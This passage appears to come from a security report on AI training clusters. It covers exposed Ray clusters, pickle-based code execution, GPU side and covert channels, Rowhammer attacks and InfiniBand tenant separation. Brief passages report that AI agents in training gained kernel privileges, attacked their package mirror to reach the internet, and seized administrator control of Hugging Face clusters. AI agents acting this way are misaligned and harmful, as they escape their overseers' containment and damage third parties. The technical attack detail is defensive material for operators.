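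A node with one tenant can still run code that the tenant does not trust. Training jobs use large amounts of outside software and may include agents that run code. AWS advises operators to treat code in containers as untrustworthy. Nanos and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI gained extra privileges partly through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. The case shows that a tenant's own workload can attack the kernel beneath it. It does not show that processor protections would have helped, because the flaw was not of the Spectre type.

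The node may also hold secrets that the job should not see, such as credentials for monitoring or shared storage. Operators can move these elsewhere before relaxing the processor protections. They should not relax the protections on nodes where agents run code, or on a host that runs several tenants' virtual machines. Secure Boot, lockdown, individual logins and remote logs should always stay on, since switching them off would save almost no training time.

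Operators who relax the protections should use a separate image for those nodes and configure the scheduler to send them only suitable jobs. When a node moves to another team, it should restart from the standard image, because settings chosen for a trusted team could otherwise remain in place for a less trusted one.

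## Exposed Ray clusters and the patching of AI runtimes

A hardened operating system gives little protection if a program on it runs commands for anyone who can connect. Several AI runtimes, the software that runs models and training jobs, have done this. Their developers wrote them for private networks, and some users later put them on the open internet.

### Why Ray accepted code without a login

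Ray is open-source software that spreads Python work across many machines. AI developers use it to prepare training data, run reinforcement learning and serve finished models. One machine, the head node, keeps track of the others. A user sends a job to the head node's job interface, and Ray runs the job's commands on the cluster.

Until late 2025, Ray's job submission interface could not check who was sending a job, so anyone who could reach it could run code with the same rights as Ray itself. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, then introduced login tokens, which it describes as the first built-in authentication for Ray's dashboard and internal interfaces.

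Ray's maintainers regard this as intended behaviour. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, a post on Anyscale's blog, that Ray exists to run the code people submit. Operators are supposed to put it inside a network boundary they control, and every machine inside that boundary is in effect allowed to submit work. Slurm also runs users' code, but it first identifies the user who sent the job.

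The public entry for Ray's missing login, CVE-2023-48022, is labelled "disputed", but the US National Vulnerability Database and Google's database of open-source flaws still list it. A second dispute followed when Ray 2.52.0 added token authentication but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* rates the severity of that default 9.3 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE Program rejected this second entry because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and the entry conflicted with the existing one.

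The maintainers are right that the design is workable on a closed network, but many users evidently did not have one. The dispute has also left CVE-2023-48022 without a fixed version, so a tool that compares version numbers cannot tell a well-protected cluster from an open one. An auditor has to try to connect to the job interface from outside the network boundary.

### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

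Oligo, which sells software that protects applications while they run, revealed the first wave of attacks in March 2024 and named it ShadowRay. Attackers had been using the open job interface since late 2023. According to Oligo, they compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and keys, and copied data from live AI jobs. Anyscale responded with advice on configuration.

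*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes renewed attacks by a different group, in a campaign that Oligo found in early November 2025 and that may have started in September 2024. The attackers found open clusters by sending out large numbers of small jobs that only contacted a server they were watching. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every node. Because the scheduler is designed to distribute programs, they needed no further flaw to spread.

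The attackers could also read the error messages from failed attempts in Ray's ordinary job history, then correct their programs and try again. They looked for AWS credentials on the machines and kept one remote-control connection open for 22 hours.

To avoid notice, the attackers used only about 60% of the processors and named their programs after system processes. On one cluster, a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. Operators should therefore also measure GPU activity outside Ray, for example through the driver or the server's power readings.

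Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers store code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they were using its competitor GitHub. When they lost their GitHub page on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Operators could have cut off the updates more reliably by blocking their nodes from public code sites.

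Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. Their article also describes the growth as tenfold, which does not fit a starting point of a few thousand. It is safest to treat the figure as a rough upper limit on the number of targets an internet scan could find. It excludes clusters that only other tenants of the same GPU cloud can reach, and there could be many of these on networks without a default-deny policy.

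### Ray's current defaults

A closed network did not protect every developer either. Many run Ray on their own laptops, where it used to reject requests from web pages by checking a label that browsers attach. Scripts in Firefox and Safari could change this label. By also tricking the browser into treating a malicious website as part of the local machine, an attacker could run commands on the laptop of a developer who visited the site.

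Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-62593, on 26 November 2025 by properly checking which site a request came from. Until version 2.54.0, a gap in this protection still let web pages send Ray requests to delete jobs or shut down model serving, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026).

On 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, CISA added the Ray vulnerability CVE-2025-62593 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. Saglam points out that every release since November 2025 had the fix.

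Ray's documentation describes a gradual move to requiring a token:

| Ray version | What changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52.0 | Fix for CVE-2025-62593; tokens available | No login unless the operator switched tokens on |
| 2.54.0 | Blocks delete requests from web pages | Login still optional |
| 2.59 | Tokens on by default for local clusters | A head node started by hand without a token gives a warning but still runs |
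| 2.61 | Tokens on by default for all clusters | Operators can still switch them off |

In Ray 2.61, a head node will not start without a token, according to Ray's development documentation from late November 2026. Operators have to give every node and user machine the same token before upgrading, or parts of the cluster won't be able to connect. Many installations will not have this safer default for some time. For example, Databricks (2026) lists Ray 2.56.0 in an updated set of AI libraries, although a managed service like Databricks can put its own login in front of Ray.

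The token is one secret shared by the whole cluster, and it never expires. Ray stores it unencrypted in a file, and also sends it unencrypted unless the operator encrypts the connection. Anyone who copies the token can submit jobs, and it does not identify who submitted them.

Once token authentication is on, a Prometheus server needs the token to collect Ray's metrics, and anyone who holds that token can also run code on the cluster. Operators can instead choose a setting that lets anyone on the network read the metrics without a token. If only one tenant can reach the network, open metrics are probably the smaller risk.

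### Files and messages that run code

An attacker without access to a job interface can sometimes run code through a malicious model file. Programs often convert an object in memory, such as a table of model weights, into a string of bytes and later rebuild it. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. Python's standard method, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. Loading a malicious file can therefore run the attacker's commands before anyone uses the model.

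Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes how IBM's security testers, in exercises for clients, used stolen cloud credentials to replace a stored model with one that ran their commands when a server loaded it. The testers needed permission to change files in storage, but only read permission on Amazon's machine-learning service itself.

A training job is exposed to the same attack whenever it resumes from a checkpoint. Someone who can change a checkpoint in pickle format may be able to run code on the training nodes. Operators should give only the job write access to its checkpoint folder, and they should store a digest of each file somewhere else. For finished weights, many developers now use safetensors, a format that stores numbers and a short description of them but no code.

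PyTorch has a safer loading mode, "weights only", that accepts a short list of harmless object types and rejects other instructions. But in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even in this mode, so people who had followed the standard advice were still vulnerable. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in January 2025 and made the safer mode the default. The public warning came in April, when teams that updated routinely already had the fix.

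Pickle is also a security risk in messages between programs. The Python version of ZeroMQ, a popular messaging library, has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. If attackers can connect to a program that uses this function, they can send it a message that runs code.

Oligo found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. In November 2025, in research it called ShadowMQ, Oligo reported nearly identical code in other inference servers (the programs that run finished models), including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Developers had copied the code between projects, and one SGLang file had a comment saying that it came from vLLM.

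Each project needed its own fix, because correcting the original code doesn't correct the copies. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. NVIDIA added a secret-key check so that the server rejects messages from outsiders. These servers matter for training too, because reinforcement learning uses them to generate the answers the model learns from.

### Trust between training processes

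The processes in a training job usually have no protection from each other. PyTorch's distributed features are meant only for internal communication, according to its security policy. For speed, they do not check who is connecting or encrypt what they send. Some of the functions for exchanging Python objects also use pickle.

Defenders should therefore assume that an attacker who controls one process in a 1,000-node job controls all of them. Authenticating every exchange between GPUs would slow training and achieve little, because the processes normally run the same code under the same account. It makes more sense to isolate the whole job from everything outside it. Work that handles untrusted material, such as unpacking downloaded files or running model-written code, belongs in a separate job with its own credentials.

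### Preparing an update

Operators need to know where a runtime is installed before they can patch it. Saglam lists places that people forget, including old base images, the machines that test new code automatically, and interactive programming notebooks that researchers may leave running for months. PyTorch packages also usually include their own copies of CUDA libraries, which do not change when operators update CUDA on the server. An inventory therefore has to cover the contents of every container image as well as the software on each node.

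The next step is to get the new version from a source the operator controls. Guo and Tomlinson cite an attack on PyTorch's test releases in December 2022. Those releases needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker put a malicious package with the same name on Python's public package index, and the installation tool gave the public one priority. For a few days, people who installed a genuine test release also got the attacker's code.

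A private mirror, an internal server with copies of approved packages, would have prevented this if the nodes could install only from it. Administrators should also pin each package by specifying its exact version and digest, so that the installer rejects any substitute. A signature adds evidence of who published the package. None of these measures can detect malicious code that the real publisher released, so a short delay before approving routine updates is useful. For an urgent security fix, waiting may be riskier than installing the update immediately.

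The package mirror also needs patching. Nanos and colleagues report that in 2026, AI agents in training at OpenAI attacked the package server that supplied their isolated environment and used it to reach the internet.

Compatibility is often the most time-consuming part of patching. Each PyTorch release supports particular CUDA versions, and each CUDA version needs a recent enough GPU driver. A newer driver normally runs programs built for older CUDA versions, so a driver fix rarely requires changes to CUDA or PyTorch. However, a PyTorch fix can require a newer CUDA version and driver. For example, if the fix comes only in a release built for CUDA 13, a node with a series 570 driver would normally need series 580 or later first. NVIDIA's compatibility libraries can sometimes make the driver upgrade unnecessary, but the container toolkit's handling of such libraries caused two of its worst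 flaws.

Many teams also compile their own additions to PyTorch, such as faster routines for part of a language model, and usually have to rebuild them for each new version. Some suppliers, such as Databricks, reduce this work by upgrading libraries as one fixed set, but an urgent fix for one library may then have to wait for the rest of the set. Developers can often avoid the wait by backporting, which means adding only the security fix to the version already in use.

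### Testing and replacing nodes

Administrators should install the update on a test node and run a short training job whose normal speed and results they know. The job should save and reload a checkpoint, and also load one saved under the old version, because a long run will have to do that after the update. Small numerical differences are normal when a library changes the order of its calculations, but a sudden change in the model's error rate is a reason to stop. Administrators should then run a second test on several nodes to check communication between them.

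Website operators usually install updates through rolling replacement, taking a few servers out of service at a time while the others keep running. This works for inference servers and for clusters with many small jobs, where the scheduler can update each node when its current job ends. It works less well within one large training job. Different versions of the communication library may be incompatible, so the whole job usually has to change versions at once.

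Operators can still do most of the work beforehand by copying the new image to every node while training continues and updating the spare nodes first. The job then saves a checkpoint, stops and restarts with the new software. A driver update takes longer because every program using the GPUs has to close, and the node often has to restart.

To verify an update, administrators should check running programs as well as installed files. A process that started before the update keeps the old library in memory until it restarts, and a kernel keeps its old driver until someone reloads it. Administrators should also check that the cluster's automation does not start new nodes from the old image. For Ray, they should test authentication by submitting a harmless job without a token, since a correct version number does not show whether authentication is on.

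### What a stop costs

If an update stops a job on 8,192 GPUs for 40 minutes, it uses up about 5,460 GPU-hours, which cost about $16,400 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. If the job stops without saving first, it also loses the work done since its last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, that loss averages half an hour of work, or about $12,300 more.

These sums are small next to the cost of the whole run, which would be about $54 million for thirteen weeks on 8,192 GPUs at the same price. Stopping for 40 minutes every week would add about $213,000, or 0.4%. If a theft of the weights would cost the company $10 million, an extra stop would need to reduce the chance of theft by more than about 0.16 percentage points to be worthwhile.

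If an update made training just 1% slower and nobody noticed for 60 days, the company would lose about 118,000 GPU-hours, worth about $354,000, or more than 21 times the cost of the stop. Skipping the test node to save an hour would therefore make sense only in an emergency.

Hardware failures also interrupt large runs. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. When a failure forces a restart, an operator who has already tested the update and copied it to the nodes can switch to it with little extra delay. Newer recovery methods may reduce these opportunities. Guo and Tomlinson describe one in which the surviving nodes recompute only the work that a failed node lost, so the job never fully restarts. An operator using such a method would have to schedule stops for updates.

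### How urgent patching has become

Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed exploitation has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018". They give no unit, and the unit is not clear from their source, a website called Zero Day Clock. One version of its table gives an average of 830 days for flaws from 2018 and 2.4 days for those from 2026. That is a drop of about 828 days, or a factor of about 346, and both figures are below 1,000. In hours, the unit in the site's formula, the drop is almost 20,000, which is far more than 1,000. Guo and Tomlinson may have used an earlier version of the figures.

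A more serious problem is that the table covers only flaws that attackers have already exploited, and the newest flaws have had little time to attract late attacks. If attackers first exploited half of each year's flaws after five days and the other half after two years, the average would be about 368 days for 2018. For 2026 it would be five days, even though attackers had not become any faster, because the later attacks would not have happened yet.

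Better record-keeping may also exaggerate the fall. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) objects that almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. A flaw that attackers used at once would seem to have been exploited slowly if nobody recorded it until a list began years later. jericho.blog also complains that the site does not define "exploit". The site's methodology page describes its measure as the time to the first working exploit, which can exist long before anyone uses it to attack a real system.

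The recent years are more comparable, and attacks in them still seem to come quickly. Half of the 483 flaws from 2025 had their first known exploit on or before the day of publication. The 2026 figures are based on only 44 flaws. Late attacks will raise the 2025 median time to exploitation somewhat, but operators should plan for some flaws to be exploited without warning. Faster patching shortens the exposure to such a flaw but doesn't prevent the first attacks.

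The number of published flaws gives mixed evidence. Nanos and colleagues found no clear general rise, and they think the increase in published flaws in NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software could simply reflect more frequent changes and wider use. They did find a significant increase among organisations in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that uses AI to find flaws, compared with similar organisations outside it. But members have a reason to advertise their fixes, and many of the study's other comparisons showed no effect. Nanos and colleagues also suggest that human reviewers may be too busy with AI-generated reports to publish new flaws promptly, in which case the count would understate the change.

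Nanos and colleagues report that agents from OpenAI began attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, on 9 July 2026. By 11 July the agents had administrator control of several of its Kubernetes clusters, and Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July. An attack this fast leaves little time to install a fix once it has started.

Ray's history suggests that operators should worry about old and exposed software at least as much as new flaws. The open job interface was public knowledge for two years before the second campaign came to light, and a fix for the browser flaw was available almost nine months before CISA's order. Monthly patching would have fixed the browser flaw well before that order, but patching would not have closed the job interface.

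A month is too long to leave a flaw unpatched if outsiders or other tenants can reach it, and CISA's three days is a more sensible target. A flaw that only the job's own processes can reach can usually wait for the next restart. Operators can often block access to a flaw while they test the permanent fix. On an exposed Ray cluster, they can add a firewall rule in minutes that closes the job interface to outsiders without stopping training.

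## Leaks between users of one GPU

Software updates cannot remove every leak between tenants, because some come from the way the chips are built. These leaks matter most when several tenants use the same GPU. Operators divide GPUs because many jobs, such as testing code or serving a small model, would leave most of a modern GPU idle.

### Three ways to divide a GPU

Time-slicing gives each program the whole GPU for a short turn. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives 250 milliseconds as a common default. A program's data can stay in GPU memory while the program waits for its next turn, so the memory may hold several tenants' data at once. Page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, prevent each program from accessing the others' data.

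NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time on different parts of the GPU. This wastes less of the chip than time-slicing when each program is small. However, the programs compete for the same caches and memory, and a serious error in one can stop the others. MPS works best for cooperating processes, such as the parts of one scientific simulation.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can divide a GPU's hardware into as many as seven slices, each with its own processing units and memory. It is available on many of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each slice also has its own cache banks, memory controllers and connections between them. The drawback is that a busy tenant cannot use another slice's idle capacity.

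A virtual GPU can use either time-slicing or MIG. A customer who rents one should ask which it uses, because the product name alone may not show how strongly the hardware separates tenants.

### Sending messages between MIG slices

An attacker can exploit a side channel, such as memory timing, without the victim's cooperation. In a covert channel, two programs cooperate to pass information through similar signals, despite a barrier meant to isolate them. For example, malicious code hidden in a software package could send a tenant's password to the attacker's program in another slice of the same GPU, even if a firewall blocked the code's network access.

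Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) demonstrated both in *PAGE404* on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a 72-core processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can use the processor's memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses each region of the processor's memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the 64-kilobyte page in use to GPU memory.

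The GPU has only 256 of these counters, and all the MIG slices share them. When the GPU needs a counter for a new region, it may reuse an old region's counter and lose that region's count. A tenant can therefore affect when a neighbour's pages move.

The receiving program accesses one of its own pages almost enough times to move it, then pauses. The sender transmits a 1 by accessing many of its own pages, which takes over the receiver's counter, or a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver then makes the last few accesses needed to move the page. If the page moves, the bit was 0; if it stays, the count was lost and the bit was 1.

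Nazaraliyev and colleagues modified NVIDIA's driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but the attack programs needed only ordinary user rights. They put the sender and receiver in separate MIG slices and sent 10,000 random bits. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two groups of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

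The tenants also shared NVIDIA's kernel driver, because containers are currently the only way to give users MIG slices on a GH200. A program that kept the driver busy could delay the movement of another tenant's pages. This created a channel that carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but it worked in only about half of the attempts.

### What a spy could learn

A spy watching the counters could also tell, with about 94% accuracy, which of ten small benchmark programs its neighbour was running. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues had altered the benchmarks to keep their data in the CPU's memory, where the counters could track it. A training job that keeps its weights and current data in GPU memory would give this spy much less to observe.

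Timing the driver did not require such changes, and it identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained their classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing.

The same method identified CPU benchmarks with up to 89% accuracy, even though they did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delays in this case to a lock on a process's memory map, but each process normally has its own lock, so it is not clear how a different tenant's program would delay the spy.

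A spy could also estimate the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt and its answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used only 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, with totals between 23 and 146 tokens. The spy was in effect timing the answer. It had to know which model was running, and the model had to handle one request at a time. Busy inference servers usually handle many at once, which would make the timing much harder to interpret.

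None of these attacks read the victim's memory. A competitor could learn which model a company was running and roughly how heavily people used it, but not the words of a prompt or the model's weights. The covert channel could carry weights only if a malicious program inside the victim's slice already had them. Even then, sending the largest Apertus model (150 GB) at 8,500 bits per second would take about four and a half years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 0.03 seconds, so the channel is a much greater danger to passwords and keys than to weights.

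NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because it was coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that the attack does not require a shared NVLink and that tenants can still interfere with each other through the driver.

NVIDIA's description of the leak as coarse is fair for the attacks demonstrated so far. NVIDIA's point about NVLink does not address the counters, which tenants share inside a single GPU. The researchers outline a finer attack that could estimate, to within 5%, how many times a victim accessed a region of memory. They recommend giving each slice its own counters and separating the driver's work for each tenant. Dividing the counters would probably require new hardware, so owners of existing GH200s can best avoid the leak by not sharing a GPU between rivals.

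### Leaks in other shared hardware

Researchers have also found leaks in GPU components that are more common than the GH200's counters. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a side channel between MIG's separate cache partitions that uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory accesses finish. *Veiled Pathways* describes a channel between MIG slices that depends on changes in the speed of the GPU's memory. Dividing the memory does not remove a leak like this if the slices still share a memory clock.

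Putting each tenant in a virtual machine does not necessarily help either. Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked virtual GPUs through the small cache that stores recent address translations. From another virtual machine, they could identify the web pages a person was viewing and reveal hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2.

Tenants with separate GPUs can still share the links between those GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) reports a covert channel over NVLink that carries about 70,600 bits per second with a 4.8% error rate. The researchers tested a server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Both GPU models are much older than those in new training clusters. An operator that gives each tenant all the GPUs in a server avoids this leak.

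### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer is more dangerous than these side channels because it lets an attacker change data. A memory chip stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Rapidly accessing one row thousands of times can disturb the charges in nearby rows and flip bits there. Chips refresh the charges regularly, with extra refreshes for the neighbours of frequently accessed rows. An attacker can sometimes overwhelm this protection by also accessing many decoy rows.

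GPUHammer was the first such attack on a GPU with its own memory. Lin and colleagues used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and flipped eight bits across the four memory sections they tested. They found no flips on an A100, which has the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) common in training clusters, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

They then attacked five image-recognition models on a time-sliced GPU. One flipped bit reduced the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80% to less than 0.1%. The effect depended on which bit flipped. In the 16-bit format these models used, changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

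The attack also depended on software that immediately reassigned the attacker's freed memory to the victim, which placed the victim's weights on a weak cell. In a training run, such an extreme weight would probably cause an obvious jump in the model's error rate, and the team could return to an earlier checkpoint. A smaller change might go unnoticed, but it would probably do less damage.

The attacks of 2026 gained much more access by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which are stored in GPU memory. An attacker who changes one entry can make an address in their own program point to another user's data. *GPUBreach* (2026) used this to read and write any part of the GPU's memory and then take control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU doesn't prevent this because it has to let the GPU access memory shared with its driver, and the driver doesn't adequately check what the GPU writes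 there.

Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* quotes the researchers as saying that they could also leak a language model's weights. They reduced models' accuracy from 80% to 0% by altering a widely used NVIDIA library in GPU memory, without changing the weights. GPUBreach is therefore a much greater threat to a shared GPU than PAGE404 if the GPU's memory is vulnerable to bit-flips.

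Two other attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, could reach the host's memory only with the IOMMU off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, so operators need to check the setting.

### What error correction can stop

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help the hardware detect and correct errors. On the A6000, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can correct one flipped bit in such a group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different place, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports the error as corrected.

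In 2025, NVIDIA recommended switching on ECC, which stopped the attacks known at the time. Lin and colleagues found that ECC used about 6.5% of the memory on an A6000 and slowed machine-learning tests by 3 to 10%. These tests ran models that were already trained, so the slowdown during training might differ.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC was not enough. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows. GPUThor accesses the rows next to its target far more often than the decoys, and produces thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. The table compares the five attacks on the same model of card with ECC off, using figures Lin and colleagues collected.

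| Attack | Flipped bits per GB on an RTX A6000 | Furthest reach shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Another tenant's model weights |
| GeForge | 18 | The host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | The host, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | The host's memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | The host, with ECC and the IOMMU on |

GPUThor also worked on the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable, with about 378,000 flips per GB.

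With ECC on, the researchers attacked four sections of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card. A malicious tenant could cause about one such crash an hour. The card under attack marked itself as defective within 18 hours.

They also caused one triple flip that ECC missed and used it to become root on the host even with the IOMMU on. The errors that ECC detected also gave them root, because the GPU kept using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before stopping, but this worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable errors without alerting the card took four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

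The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the researchers showed this only on the A6000. The other cards were rented, and the provider did not let customers enable ECC, which is worrying because it left tenants without even this basic protection.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a group that pools research computers, passed it on to its members. The advice is to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review which users share GPUs. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. Monitoring helps because attackers usually cause many errors before they find one they can exploit, but the A6000's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

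### Whether training GPUs are vulnerable

The four cards that GPUThor affected all use GDDR6, whereas most large training clusters use GPUs with HBM. GPUThor caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM, or on several newer cards, most of which also use GDDR6. These results offer limited reassurance, because the A100 and A30 are old by the standards of new clusters and a different access pattern might still cause flips.

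*ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports that a related kind of disturbance attack flipped bits in four HBM2 chips, but only after they went one to four seconds without a refresh. Memory in use normally refreshes every few hundredths of a second, so this does not show that an attacker could do the same on a working GPU.

HBM-based training GPUs also have error correction (ECC). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips switch it on automatically. This correction would hide single bit flips from an attacker but might mishandle several at once. Lin and colleagues warn that ECC on the A100 would not stop an attack based on triple flips, though nobody has yet shown how to cause them on that GPU.

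MIG should stop a tenant from flipping bits in a neighbour's data, because it puts the two tenants' data in separate parts of memory. GPUHammer infers this from MIG's design and does not test it. It is also unclear whether a tenant who corrupted the page tables for their own slice could then access memory outside it.

### Data left in GPU memory

A tenant can sometimes read a previous user's data without any of these techniques, because freeing memory does not necessarily erase it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination that did not clear local memory, a small, fast area for intermediate results, before another program could read it.

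On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 5.5 MB leaked each time the GPU ran a task. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the leak totaled about 181 MB per query, enough for an attacker to reconstruct the answer. The attacker could be in a different container, since containers do not control what remains in GPU memory.

Today a GPU driver normally overwrites main GPU memory with zeroes before giving it to another program. Operators can add a GPU reset or a full restart between tenants. Providers rarely explain which of these they do. Clearing main memory does not guarantee that caches, local memory and counters are clean. On the GH200, for example, Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that page counters kept their values after a program ended if another program was still using the GPU. The counters returned to zero only when a program started on an idle GPU.

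A check that memory is free, like the one on Alps, does not show that earlier data has been erased. An operator can test for leftover data by filling a GPU's memory with a known pattern in one job and searching for it in the next. The test should include local memory and use the cluster's normal handover procedure, because a manual restart might clear data that the automatic procedure leaves behind.

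### Choosing how to share

| Arrangement | Main hardware risks that remain | Suitable tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing or MPS | Side channels, crashes and, on vulnerable cards, changed or stolen data | One team, or teams that trust one another |
| MIG | Side and covert channels through parts that the slices still share | Departments of one organization, or strangers whose activity is not secret |
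| Whole GPUs in a shared server | Traffic on links between GPUs, and attacks on the host | Strangers with less sensitive work, each in a virtual machine |
| Whole servers | Data and firmware left by the previous tenant | Rivals, and laboratories with secret weights |

MIG is the best of the three ways to divide a GPU among unrelated tenants, but it partitions only the hardware. Tenants who use their slices from containers still share a kernel and driver, and a flaw in either could expose far more than a side channel would. Where the hardware allows, a provider should put each slice in its own virtual machine.

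Large training jobs avoid most of these problems because they normally hold all the GPUs in each server, so no other tenant can time the caches, compete for the counters or place data in the same memory. Anything the previous user left behind is still a risk, and so is traffic outside the server, where tenants may compete for the same network cards and switches.

An attack can also come from a job's own code. GPUThor's takeover with ECC on needed only an unprivileged program that could use the GPU, with no second tenant. A laboratory that lets AI agents run code should therefore keep them off GDDR6 workstation cards attached to important hosts, or use passthrough to give the agents' GPU to a virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. The IOMMU has to be on in either case.

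## Separating tenants on the training network

Tenants who rent whole servers do not share a GPU or a kernel, but their servers usually connect to the same switches. A training job sends most of its traffic over the back-end network by RDMA, and the usual tools for separating network traffic do not work on RDMA.

### Why firewalls miss RDMA traffic

An ordinary program gives its data to the kernel, which puts it into packets and passes them to the network card. Server firewalls and most Kubernetes network policies filter packets at this stage.

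RDMA uses the kernel only to set up a connection. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy et al., 2025) describes how a program requests an endpoint from the network card's kernel driver and registers the memory that the card may use. The endpoint includes queues that the card can read directly. The program then writes commands into these queues, and the card sends the data without involving the kernel. The kernel can refuse to create an endpoint, but it cannot inspect or block the packets that the endpoint later sends.

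To read or write registered memory over RDMA, a remote machine must supply a number called an R_Key, which the receiving network card checks. But *Noisy Neighbor* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2025) cites earlier research in which attackers inferred such keys and hijacked connections. It is safer to prevent one tenant's RDMA packets from reaching another tenant at all. Network cards and switches have to enforce this, and the switch matters most on bare metal, where the tenant controls all the software on the server.

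### InfiniBand partition keys

On an InfiniBand network, a program called the subnet manager configures every card and switch. It divides the network into partitions, and each ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key. The lower 15 bits of the key give the partition's number. The top bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Two ports can communicate if the lower 15 bits of their keys match and at least one port is a full member.

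Administrators write these keys in hexadecimal, where each digit represents four bits. In partition 0x0012, a limited member has the key 0x0012 and a full member has the key 0x8012, because setting the top bit adds 8 to the first digit.

| One port's key | Other port's key | Can they communicate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0x8012 | 0x8012 | Yes, both are full members of the same partition |
| 0x8012 | 0x0012 | Yes, one is a full member |
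| 0x0012 | 0x0012 | No, both are limited members |
| 0x8012 | 0x8013 | No, the partitions differ |

A port can belong to several partitions, and one match is enough for two ports to communicate. The network's managers reach ports through the default partition, 0x7fff, so every port normally belongs to it. This shared partition could also let tenants reach each other. NVIDIA recommends making tenants' servers limited members of the default partition and giving each tenant a private partition as well. The servers can then use the default partition to reach the managers, which are full members, but not each other.

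InfiniBand requires network cards to check partition keys but makes the checks optional in switches, according to the IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning*. Oracle, which rents InfiniBand clusters to tenants with root access, checks keys in both places. Its cards accept only signed firmware, so a tenant cannot install a version that skips the check. The switch checks each packet again and reports mismatches to the subnet manager, which alerts Oracle's staff.

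### The two misconfigured clusters

In their 2026 survey, Nanos and colleagues found two clusters where these settings were wrong. They used only standard InfiniBand diagnostic tools, which one of the providers had already installed for them.

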